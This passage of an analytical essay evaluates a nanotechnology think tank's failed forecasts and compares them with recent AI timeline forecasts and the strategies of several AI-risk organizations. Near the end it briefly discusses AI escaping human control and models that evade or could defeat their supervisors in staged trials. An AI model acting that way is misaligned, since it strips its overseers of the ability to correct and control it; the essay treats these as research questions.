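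The calculation allows for other uses of the founders' time by comparing CRN with a malaria charity, but technical research was a closer alternative. Freitas and Merkle's study of how to build diamond led to Moriarty's grant, so it did affect research spending. Phoenix, an engineer, might have done more for the subject by working on the fabricator that his nanofactory design assumed, although faster progress would not have been safer if CRN was right about the dangers.

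CRN's most useful request was for a feasibility study, which would have cost little and been worth having whatever it found. The case for creating a world authority at once depended on the study's findings. Open Philanthropy came to a similar view in its 2015 review of the field. It thought policy research might have little effect until people agreed more about whether and when the technology was feasible, and that it might be better to wait until then.

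On these numbers, CRN was a defensible gamble for two people spending their own time, but it would have been much harder to justify as a large public programme.

### Who used CRN's work

Treder wrote in 2008 that CRN had accomplished "a great deal" by sharpening the discussion, forcing its concerns onto the agenda and moving the mainstream closer to its views. He did not name a law, budget or treaty that changed as a result. *Mike Treder*, a biography on the website for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, credits him with more than 30 articles and papers and numerous media interviews. That is a lot of work for an unpaid writer, but it doesn't show that others used the work.

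Technical writers cited CRN mainly on grey goo. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quoted its explanation of the subject at length. They also argued that governments should ban the most dangerous replicators and regulate safer systems lightly, much as governments treat kites, airliners and ballistic missiles differently. But they credited that proposal to a paper Freitas published in 2000, two years before CRN existed, and said that Phoenix and Drexler had partly echoed it in 2004.

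CRN also reached some students. The supporting materials for a set of university-level lecture notes include a copy of Phoenix and Treder's paper on the restricted nanofactory, printed from CRN's website in November 2007. The copy does not show whether the lecturer recommended the proposal or criticized it. The Dartmouth article took its account of the arms race from a chapter by Treder and Phoenix in *Nanoethics*, a 2007 textbook, and repeated their example of a factory whose copies could supply every household in the world within a month. The writer called this "probably quite extreme" but still recommended caution.

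*International Regulatory Regimes for Nanotechnology*, a preliminary draft by Abbott, Gopalan and other law scholars at Arizona State University, cited CRN's 2003 work on the possible dangers of military use, terrorist use and economic disruption. The scholars did not adopt CRN's remedy. Because so much was uncertain, they preferred to start with informal exchanges between regulators and non-binding standards. States could later sign a framework convention, a treaty that starts with modest duties such as sharing information and adds stricter ones as its members learn more.

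There is less evidence that CRN influenced security studies than its emphasis on war would suggest. Ibrügger, a German member of parliament, quoted CRN's warning about the risks of doing nothing. But he placed CRN under the "libertarian" approach to regulation, alongside the physicist Freeman Dyson, who trusted scientists to guide the technology wisely. He thus used CRN's argument against a ban but passed over its proposal for worldwide restrictions. He took his treaty ideas from Jürgen Altmann and Sean Howard instead. Altmann, a German researcher on military technology, wanted to ban autonomous killing machines and missiles below a certain size. Howard had drafted an "Inner Space Treaty", modelled on the treaty that governs outer space.

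Ibrügger ended by asking parliaments to debate the subject and scientists to study it further. He thought a separate treaty might be worth considering if progress was as fast as enthusiasts expected. CRN may have encouraged him, but he had already advised governments, in a 2001 report written before CRN existed, to follow nanotechnology closely.

Vandermolen (2006), a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, came closer to CRN's position. His article in *Air & Space Power Journal*, *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, argued that the United States should lead an international effort to regulate molecular manufacturing. He wrote of "fabricators", as Phoenix did, and expected arms races to unfold in weeks or months. The similarity suggests that he had read some of the same literature, but Gubrud and Drexler had made many of the same points. He also had a better reason than CRN for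 starting early. He wanted governments to begin soon because the date was uncertain and regulation would be slow to arrange, so his case did not fail when 2015 and 2020 passed.

By 2014 CRN had almost disappeared from this literature. In *Nanotechnology in a Globalized World*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Clunan and Rodine-Hardy (2014) described a future of self-copying factories, an expensive arms race and collapsing trade. These were CRN's main fears, but the study credited them to an article by Altmann and Gubrud. Its ten pages of references include a chapter co-written by Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute but nothing by Treder, Phoenix or CRN. Clunan and Rodine-Hardy found that rules specific to military nanotechnology were "generally absent", eleven years after CRN had called for a global administration.

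Open Philanthropy took CRN more seriously. Phoenix was one of the five people it interviewed for its review, and it listed his and Treder's 2008 chapter among its sources. One reason it gave for looking into the subject was that broad surveys of global catastrophic risk discussed it. The book the chapter appeared in was such a survey, so CRN probably helped to bring the subject to the foundation's attention. Open Philanthropy judged that the technology did "not yet pose a significant risk", and its review ended with a list of open questions and no commitment to fund anything.

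Many of the people who took up CRN's work already knew its founders or moved in the same circle. *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), a notice of the first essays by CRN's task force, lists one by Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who co-edited *Nanoethics* a year later. Nick Bostrom served on the task force and co-edited the 2008 risk volume. Nick Beckstead, who prepared Open Philanthropy's review, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where Drexler was a colleague. Ideas often spread this way, and the editors may well have chosen the chapters on merit. But citations among a few connected people are weaker evidence of influence than citations from the same number of strangers.

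No public record shows a government, funder or international body doing something different because of CRN. The British reviewers of 2004 cited a paper that Phoenix had written with Drexler but still dismissed molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council's committee recommended experiments after inviting Phoenix to speak, but its members had already wanted to examine the subject. CRN may have influenced officials in private, but nobody has documented a case.

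### What would still be useful later

Some of CRN's work was worthless without an early date, and some did not depend on a date at all.

| CRN's work | Needed an early date? | What is left if nanofactories come much later |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of near certainty by 2020 | Yes | Nothing |
| Call in 2003 to start building a global authority at once | Yes | The problem of who would run the controls |
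| Eight scenarios | Partly | A way of testing policies, with settings that are out of date |
| Analysis of the arms race | No | Most of it, if factories can copy themselves quickly |
| Separate controls for the factory and its products | No | The principle, but not all the details |
| Explanation of grey goo | No | All of it |

Treder's definition of responsible nanotechnology also includes no forecast date. Its aims were to prevent an arms race, avoid a monopoly, share the benefits widely and attend to the environment. These aims are sensible but too general to save a future official much work.

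Separating the factory from its products is the most valuable item in the table, and the idea has lasted. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excludes weapons. CRN's detailed version is less durable because it assumed people would design products from ready-made blocks of diamond. If the first useful factory works in water with folded proteins, someone will have to redesign the blocks and reassess which ones are dangerous.

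Policy work that doesn't depend on a forecast date can still become outdated. By 2014, when GiveWell interviewed him, Phoenix had turned against the single development programme that CRN had proposed. If governments had taken CRN's advice in 2003, they might have spent a decade building an institution that one of its designers no longer favoured. Abbott and colleagues had warned more generally that regulations are hard to amend once enacted.

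The value of doing policy work early depends on how far ahead outsiders can see a nanofactory coming. If governments need longer than that to agree on controls, they have to start before the first clear signs. Treder thought agreement might take twenty years. With only five years' warning, governments would then have to start fifteen years before the first clear signs, and CRN's early work would be very useful. With twenty-five years' warning, they could wait for the signs and still have time to agree.

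The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the technology was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer unless somebody developed it in a secret project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was, and only Phoenix thought it could escape notice. Public evidence suggests a long warning time, since the best published work in 2026 consists of patterns of a few carbon atoms. This makes CRN's preparation in 2003 less valuable, but it still has some value because a later group could start from CRN's analysis, including its mistakes.

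### What the false alarm cost

Missing the 2020 forecast ought to have reduced people's trust in CRN. The absence of a nanofactory was nearly fourteen times as likely on a sceptic's estimate of 5 per cent as on CRN's "almost certain". If an official had thought the two estimates equally credible in 2005, the chance that CRN had the better one should have fallen after 2020 to

1 ÷ (1 + 14) ≈ 0.07

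or about 7 per cent, down from 50.

This is a reason to distrust CRN's dates, but hardly a reason to reject its explanation of why a factory that copies itself would be hard to control. In practice few people separate the two, and CRN made that harder by presenting the date as the reason to read everything else. Abbott and colleagues thought that experts and policymakers could lose legitimacy if they acted early on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. They were writing about regulation in general, but the point applies to anyone who next warns about nanofactories, perhaps with much better evidence.

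There is little sign that this harm has been large so far. Open Philanthropy consulted Phoenix after the earliest date in CRN's forecast had passed, and reported without ridicule that he and Drexler still thought a powerful version of the technology was possible within a decade, with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Few officials had relied on CRN's forecast, so few had reason to feel misled.

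Warnings may also have made scientists less willing to work on the technology. Phoenix told GiveWell's interviewer that researchers in the field began to face career limits in the mid-1990s. He blamed doubts about feasibility and leaders in nanotechnology who feared that talk of danger would lead policymakers to cut their funding. CRN did not cause these problems, which began years before it was founded. But its warnings about arms races probably reinforced those leaders' fears, even as CRN complained that scientists ignored the subject.

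The more serious possible harm is that governments might have joined the race CRN feared. Clunan and Rodine-Hardy counted more than sixty countries that set up nanotechnology programmes between 2001 and 2014, many hoping to overtake richer or stronger rivals. They quoted Vladimir Putin calling for an "innovation army" to keep up in a new arms race. These programmes concerned ordinary nanotechnology, and nothing connects them with CRN. But they show that governments tend to spend money on a technology when they hear that it will decide who is powerful. If CRN had persuaded them that nanofactories were almost certain by 2020, some would probably have done the same.

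## How far AI forecasts resemble CRN's

Some people who doubt warnings about AI point to earlier warnings about nanotechnology. Applied to CRN, their argument has five steps:

1. CRN was a small, sincere group, and its technical arguments used accepted physics.
2. It said that a technology powerful enough to transform the world, or wreck it, would probably arrive in about ten years.
3. The technology did not arrive.
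4. The people who now warn that very powerful AI is a few years away resemble CRN.
5. Their warnings therefore deserve a heavy discount.

CRN's record bears out the first three statements. The other two are harder to establish, because the two cases may differ in ways that matter, and one failure may not be reason to discount AI forecasts by much. Someone could also distrust the dates forecast for powerful AI and still think the technology dangerous.

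Published versions of the argument usually concern Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than CRN. Yudkowsky did much to start the study of risks from AI. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's first piece of evidence was Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast from 1999. He did not conclude that AI is safe, and wrote that its risks deserve extremely serious attention. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, used the same forecast to mock people who multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. It ends by requesting $1 million a year to build friendly AI before nanobots arrive. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, a sceptical website,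 lists the forecast under superintelligence.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* states that it does not predict that AI will fail. The essay is mostly about nanotechnology in the broad, government-funded sense. It argues that the public picture of tiny machines was wrong but the research succeeded, since quantum dots now colour television screens and fatty nanoparticles carry the RNA in Covid vaccines. Researchers could drop the picture, and eventually the word "nanotechnology", while about $45 billion of federal money since 2001 gave them time. The author thinks this would be harder for AI, because AI companies are also selling the picture of a thinking machine.

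That is a reasonable warning to investors, but it has little to do with CRN. CRN's forecast was about nanofactories, and improvements in television screens don't make it any less wrong. The author also credits Smalley with showing why Drexler's machines would fail, but Jones and Moriarty, sceptics themselves, rejected Smalley's main objections.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast

Many of the same people worried about both molecular manufacturing and AI. Kurzweil and Bostrom served on CRN's task force and also wrote about superhuman AI. In *Coming soon (or not)*, published on Soft Machines, Jones described a film Kurzweil was planning. It was to include interviews with Drexler and Yudkowsky, and a story in which the heroine foils an attack by self-replicating nanobots.

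Yudkowsky is the clearest case because he gave dates for both nanotechnology and AI. In March 1999, aged 19, he told a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", a passage den Otter (1999) quoted in a reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, and his most realistic date for an AI that improved itself beyond human level was 2020.

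When another member called the discussion out of touch with reality, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that nothing protects the Earth from destruction. He asked why, if there was obviously a 1 per cent chance of it, the chance could not be 10, 70 or 95 per cent. His argument shows that nobody can rule out a high number, but it gives no reason to believe one.

Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, with 2010 as the target date for the "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He put the chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 at 95 per cent and between 2007 and 2015 at 65 per cent, with a median date of 2012. He had started from experts' guesses, including a date of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler, and adjusted them for recent developments. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led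 him to move the median to "2010, or earlier". CRN later brought its dates forward on much the same kind of evidence.

His 95 per cent forecast for 2020 has a Brier score of 0.90, slightly worse than CRN's 0.86. He had assumed that no other breakthrough, such as superhuman AI, would come first. None did before 2020, so the forecast still counts as a miss. He also wrongly expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI.

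Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world unless somebody built a superhuman AI first, so he wanted to build one quickly. Garfinkel understood this to be a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had proposed in his plan. The institute began in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known organizations warning about AI. Yudkowsky also wanted people to have designs ready for space stations where part of humanity could survive if nanotechnology came first.

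Yudkowsky named Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* among the arguments that had convinced him. He and CRN both drew on Drexler and Gubrud, so their missed dates are closer to one failure than to two independent ones.

On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Garfinkel accepted that it might be unfair to cite the work of a twenty-year-old, but thought it relevant because the belief was so similar to Yudkowsky's later one about AI. He also acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions. The episode is a good reason not to accept Yudkowsky's dates on his authority. It is much weaker evidence about AI, since many people who now expect powerful AI soon never forecast a nanofactory.

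### Nanofactories in 2005 and AI in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. His figures help show how different AI and molecular manufacturing were when people made forecasts about them.

| | Molecular manufacturing in 2005 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working product | None | Systems that write software and prove new theorems |
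| Measurable trend | None | The length of task that AI can do, which reached three hours in April |
| Money | Little or none of the US nanotechnology budget | At least ten times all US federal nanotechnology spending since 2001 |
| Paying users | None | $100 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July |
| Expert opinion | Most thought it too early to predict | Divided over the date, by decades |
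| Remaining step | A first fabricator, which nobody knew how to build | AI that does AI research unaided, which companies have achieved in part |

AI forecasts differ greatly from CRN's because AI already has customers, who test it every day, whereas nobody could test a fabricator. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected. This use settles whether anyone can build the basic machine, the question on which CRN's forecast failed, but it does not show what AI will be able to do in 2030.

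Funding also matters because Phoenix's shortest forecast depended on a government programme that never came. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* estimates that AI investment is at least ten times the nanotechnology total, and nearly all of the AI money is private. A forecast that AI will advance quickly given enough spending therefore already has the spending it depends on, at least while investors keep paying.

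The trends are less dependable than they look. The research organization METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and the three hours in the table is the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. In June METR (2026) reported that its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its staff treated the results, so the figure is hard to interpret. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores near the maximum. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026, leaving little room to measure further progress.

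CRN mistook progress in microscopes for progress towards a factory, and AI forecasters could make a similar mistake. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. FrontierMath problems have checkable answers. The three researchers expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change.

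The two forecasts are most alike in their reliance on a feedback loop. Phoenix expected factories to build more factories, and many AI forecasters expect AI to do AI research, so that each generation helps build a better one. The fully automated version of this AI research loop is called recursive self-improvement. Phoenix thought his loop could turn one fabricator into a tabletop factory in about 40 days. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within a year of automating all coding.

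Part of the AI loop is already running, whereas no part of Phoenix's loop existed in 2005. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out a late stage of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that people make fewer than 10 percent of the decisions about direction in the work the company gives its Claude models. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

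The research group Epoch AI tested the missing part. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe choosing a recent training method that people had invented and the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked AI agents to find their own improvement that worked as well. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. In the full report, Owen (2026) answers the title's question with "No".

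The test is an early version and covers only one method, so it cannot show how far away automated research is. It does give forecasters a measurement of the most important step, which CRN never had. They will need to keep changing the method being tested, because two newer models already had information about it and did better partly for that reason.

### How recent AI forecasts have fared

Todd found that most forecasts of AI progress had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

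| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Tasks AI can do with 80 per cent success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
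| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though the proof awaits formal validation |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result fits his 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he included himself among those whose forecasts were too slow, and anyone can check most of the numbers. Most of the forecasts he scored were of test scores and sales, which is a more serious limitation. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

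AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By August this anonymous website had settled five prominent predictions, and only one had come true. It was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete.

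Both results can be right, because the Ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, while Todd scored ordinary estimates of particular numbers. CRN's forecast was more like those in the Ledger because it gave a date for a single dramatic event.

One of the most influential AI forecasts erred in the other direction, judging by what people expect now. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when the industry could afford that much. Her report is known as "Bio Anchors" because she based the estimate on comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a brain does. She arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, judged this about twenty years too late.

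A simplified version shows what went wrong. Training the best model of 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the distance to human-level AI was something like twelve powers of ten. If effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) grows by a factor g each year, the time needed in years is

12 ÷ log₁₀ g

Cotra's assumptions put growth, g, at about 3.6, which gives 22 years. Later measurements put it at 10.7, which gives 12 years. The real models are more complicated, but rerunning a 2023 version with the measured growth moves its forecast date to 2030.

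Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because she expected software efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it actually improved by about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other. Phoenix had also paid least attention to the part of his forecast that failed, the first fabricator, but his mistake made the forecast too early.

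Human-level AI has not arrived, so the review compared Cotra's date with newer forecasts rather than with the event. Treder made a similar comparison in 2008, when he treated a shift in opinion towards CRN's dates as a sign that those dates were right. The case against Bio Anchors is stronger than Treder's argument, because researchers have measured the growth in computing and found it much faster than Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had argued that the 2050s was too late a date because somebody would probably invent a new approach first. No such approach has appeared, but existing methods have advanced quickly enough to make his conclusion look fairly sound.

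The more aggressive AI forecasts have predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed in their own scenario. They raised their estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, a development forecast for ten years ahead takes about fifteen. CRN did much worse, since between 2005 and 2008 its forecast dates moved about a year later for each year that passed.

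Other experts still expect a long wait. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. If they are right, Cotra's date may not have been too late.

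Todd's results are a reason to move those dates earlier, since experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores and revenue would grow. But the panel was forecasting a much harder milestone. A system could excel at nearly every profession and still miss it because of a few that involve unusual judgement or little usable data. Those are the kinds of work where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see AI as weakest.

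Few people who have followed both fields would now give similar dates for molecular manufacturing and advanced AI, but opinions about the two used to be closer. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it possible that people would have both molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI in a century, but less likely than enthusiasts thought. The Foresight Institute's more optimistic *Singularity, part 4* predicted nanomachinery by 2030 or 2040 without a large programme, and economic pressure from AI by 2030.

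### What one failure is worth

Suppose somebody knew nothing about AI except that a group like CRN had warned about it. Laplace's rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, offers a way to use CRN's record. If s out of n similar warnings came true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any cases are known, every possible success rate is equally likely. With no cases, it therefore gives a 1/2 chance that the next warning is right. With CRN as the only case, s is 0 and n is 1, so the chance falls to 1/3.

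The result depends heavily on which cases count as similar. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb might be possible. The United States tested one six years later. Counting this successful forecast along with CRN's failed one brings the chance back to 1/2.

A sceptic could instead use the history of AI, which is a closer match than nanotechnology. But The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions can't show how often AI forecasts come true, because it collects only mistakes. Its six oldest entries, from 1958 to 1988, include Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985 and Marvin Minsky's that a machine would match an average person by 1978. Counting all six as failures would give such forecasts a 1/8 chance of coming true, though one of them, that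 a computer would be world chess champion by 1968, came true late, in 1997.

Evidence about the technology itself changes the odds that a warning is right. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the warning were right than if it were wrong. The table uses an invented value of ten for this ratio.

| Evidence about the technology | Chance the warning is right, ignoring CRN | Chance after counting CRN's failure |
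|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| Ten times likelier if the warning is right | 91% | 83% |
| Ten times likelier if the warning is wrong | 9% | 5% |

CRN's failure halves the odds in every row, but it lowers the probability by 17 percentage points without other evidence and by only 8 or 4 with it.

Even this probably gives CRN too much weight. People consult the record of similar warnings mainly when they cannot judge the subject for themselves. An official in 2005 who could not assess Phoenix's chemistry had good reason to ask how often such groups were right. By 2026 an official could try the AI systems, look at the companies' accounts and read the results of tests like Epoch's. CRN's record adds little to that evidence.

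The evidence that AI will be an important technology is overwhelming, but the evidence that it will surpass professionals in every desk job by 2032 is weaker. Rapid progress on benchmarks would also be quite likely if AI took until 2050 to surpass professionals in the last few jobs.

### From capability to catastrophe

Evidence about what AI can do supports only part of the warnings. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes one:

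P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given capable AI)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe given capable AI is 5 per cent. If good benchmark results raise the chance of capable AI by some date from 20 to 90 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 1 to 4.5 per cent. Further progress on benchmarks could raise it to at most 5 per cent. Whether the true figure is nearer to 1 per cent or 50 depends mostly on what happens after capable AI arrives, which a mathematics test cannot measure.

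CRN's essays did little to show that a country with nanofactories could attack without suffering retaliation, and the case for an AI arms race has a similar gap. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage. Countries would then have a reason to race even if caution favoured slowing down. Gubrud had expected much the same of AI in 1997. Nobody knows how large a lead a country would need to attack a nuclear power safely, or whether any lead would be enough.

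A long, hidden lead is less likely with AI than CRN feared it would be with nanofactories. The data centres that train leading models are large and use a great deal of electricity, so a rival could find them more easily than it could find a nanofactory. A trained model is also a computer file, and a spy who copied it would obtain much of what the leading country had paid for.

Other warnings concern AI that escapes human control. Garfinkel argued that the classic version of this case assumed a very sudden jump in ability, and that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for such a jump convincing. He thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments had important gaps and did not justify the roughly 50 per cent chance of disaster that Yudkowsky recalls believing in at the time. Since Garfinkel wrote in 2022, the automation of AI research has made a fast jump easier to imagine. But *When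 AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that experts still disagreed about how far that automation could go. It set out the assumptions behind their disagreement and the evidence that might settle it.

AI researchers can test some of these steps on existing systems, while CRN had no fabricator to experiment on. They can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether today's models evade their supervisors in staged trials. But a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence about a system that could defeat its supervisors and recognise that it could. Nobody has yet found a small, safe experiment that would show how such a system would behave, or what a government would do if it alone had one.

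## Planning for an early arrival of AI that may not come

Several organizations now plan their work around short timelines, meaning the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. They have much better evidence than CRN had for nanofactories, but like CRN, they have to decide what to hurry, what to drop, and what to do if the technology doesn't arrive by the expected date.

### Four organizations and their dates

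Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said it could pass for a slightly garbled history of what then happened. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, joined him. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote the AI 2027 scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through.

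Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced *AI 2027* as a "highly uncertain" story, but many readers took its title as a prediction. The two thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at almost any mental task. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI, were later. The table gives these medians, and most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

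| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was about three years away in both April 2025 and April 2026. CRN's forecast dates moved later in the same way between 2005 and 2008. One year is too short to show a pattern, though, and between 2018 and 2022 his median had moved earlier, from about 2070 to 2027.

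AI Futures Project was new and had no older work to drop. When a forecast date looks wrong, it publishes a revised one with the reasons, and it plans to do this about every three months. It has also begun to write about slower futures, and it released a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, gave up much more. In March 2025, its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The staff would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. They kept their old articles online, went ahead with a nearly finished careers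 guide, and invited other people to start advice services in fields such as nuclear security.

80,000 Hours has since pushed back its date for AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) now refers to AGI "within the next decade". A footnote explains that staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but give neither period more than a 50 per cent chance. 80,000 Hours has kept the same strategy, which it calls a bet that might not pay off. It promises to identify signs that the bet is going wrong, but the announcement lists none.

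Until about 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, worked mainly on the technical problem of making very capable AI safe. It then decided that researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and largely abandoned this work. MIRI (2025) describes a new programme of public warnings and draft treaties, with a small amount of continuing technical research.

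MIRI avoids giving a date for superintelligence, so it has no plan for what to do if one passes. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says its researchers would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that Szilard could not have told Roosevelt in 1939 that the first atomic bomb would be ready in six years.

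PauseAI, a volunteer network that wants an international treaty to halt work on the most powerful AI systems, is the most similar of the four to CRN. Its *FAQ* says superintelligence "might take months, it might take decades". PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* concedes that experts' past predictions about AI were too optimistic, but still advises people to act as if AGI could arrive within months. Taken literally, this advice would rule out PauseAI's own plan, because governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. CRN's call for a world authority had the same problem.

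### Five practices

CRN's mistakes suggest five practices for a group that expects a technology soon:

1. State probabilities instead of using phrases like "almost certainly".
2. Keep conditional forecasts apart from unconditional ones.
3. Name in advance the observations that would move the date.
4. Do not let the case for funding rest on the date alone.
5. Separate the work that needs an early date from the work that does not.

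Only the AI Futures Project gives numerical probabilities. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo's April forecast gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, the forecast will have a respectable Brier score of 0.06. MIRI's remark that it would not be surprised by an arrival in two or five years cannot be scored, and neither can CRN's "might by 2010", but MIRI's twenty-year limit could turn out to be wrong.

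Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI systems will resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". CRN also used the phrase "almost certainly", and if it is read the same way here, a miss would score as badly as CRN's did.

Forecasts of AI also carry a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that nobody slows the work down. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about this, and decided only in August 2026 that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants an ordinary forecast has to allow for a slowdown, as with Phoenix's government programme. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 if governments leave it alone and a 10 per cent chance if they intervene, and that the chance of intervention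 is 25 per cent. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475

The condition matters most to MIRI and PauseAI. If governments signed the treaty they want, the early dates would pass without the predicted AI because the campaign had worked. That explanation would seem like an excuse unless the groups had stated the condition beforehand.

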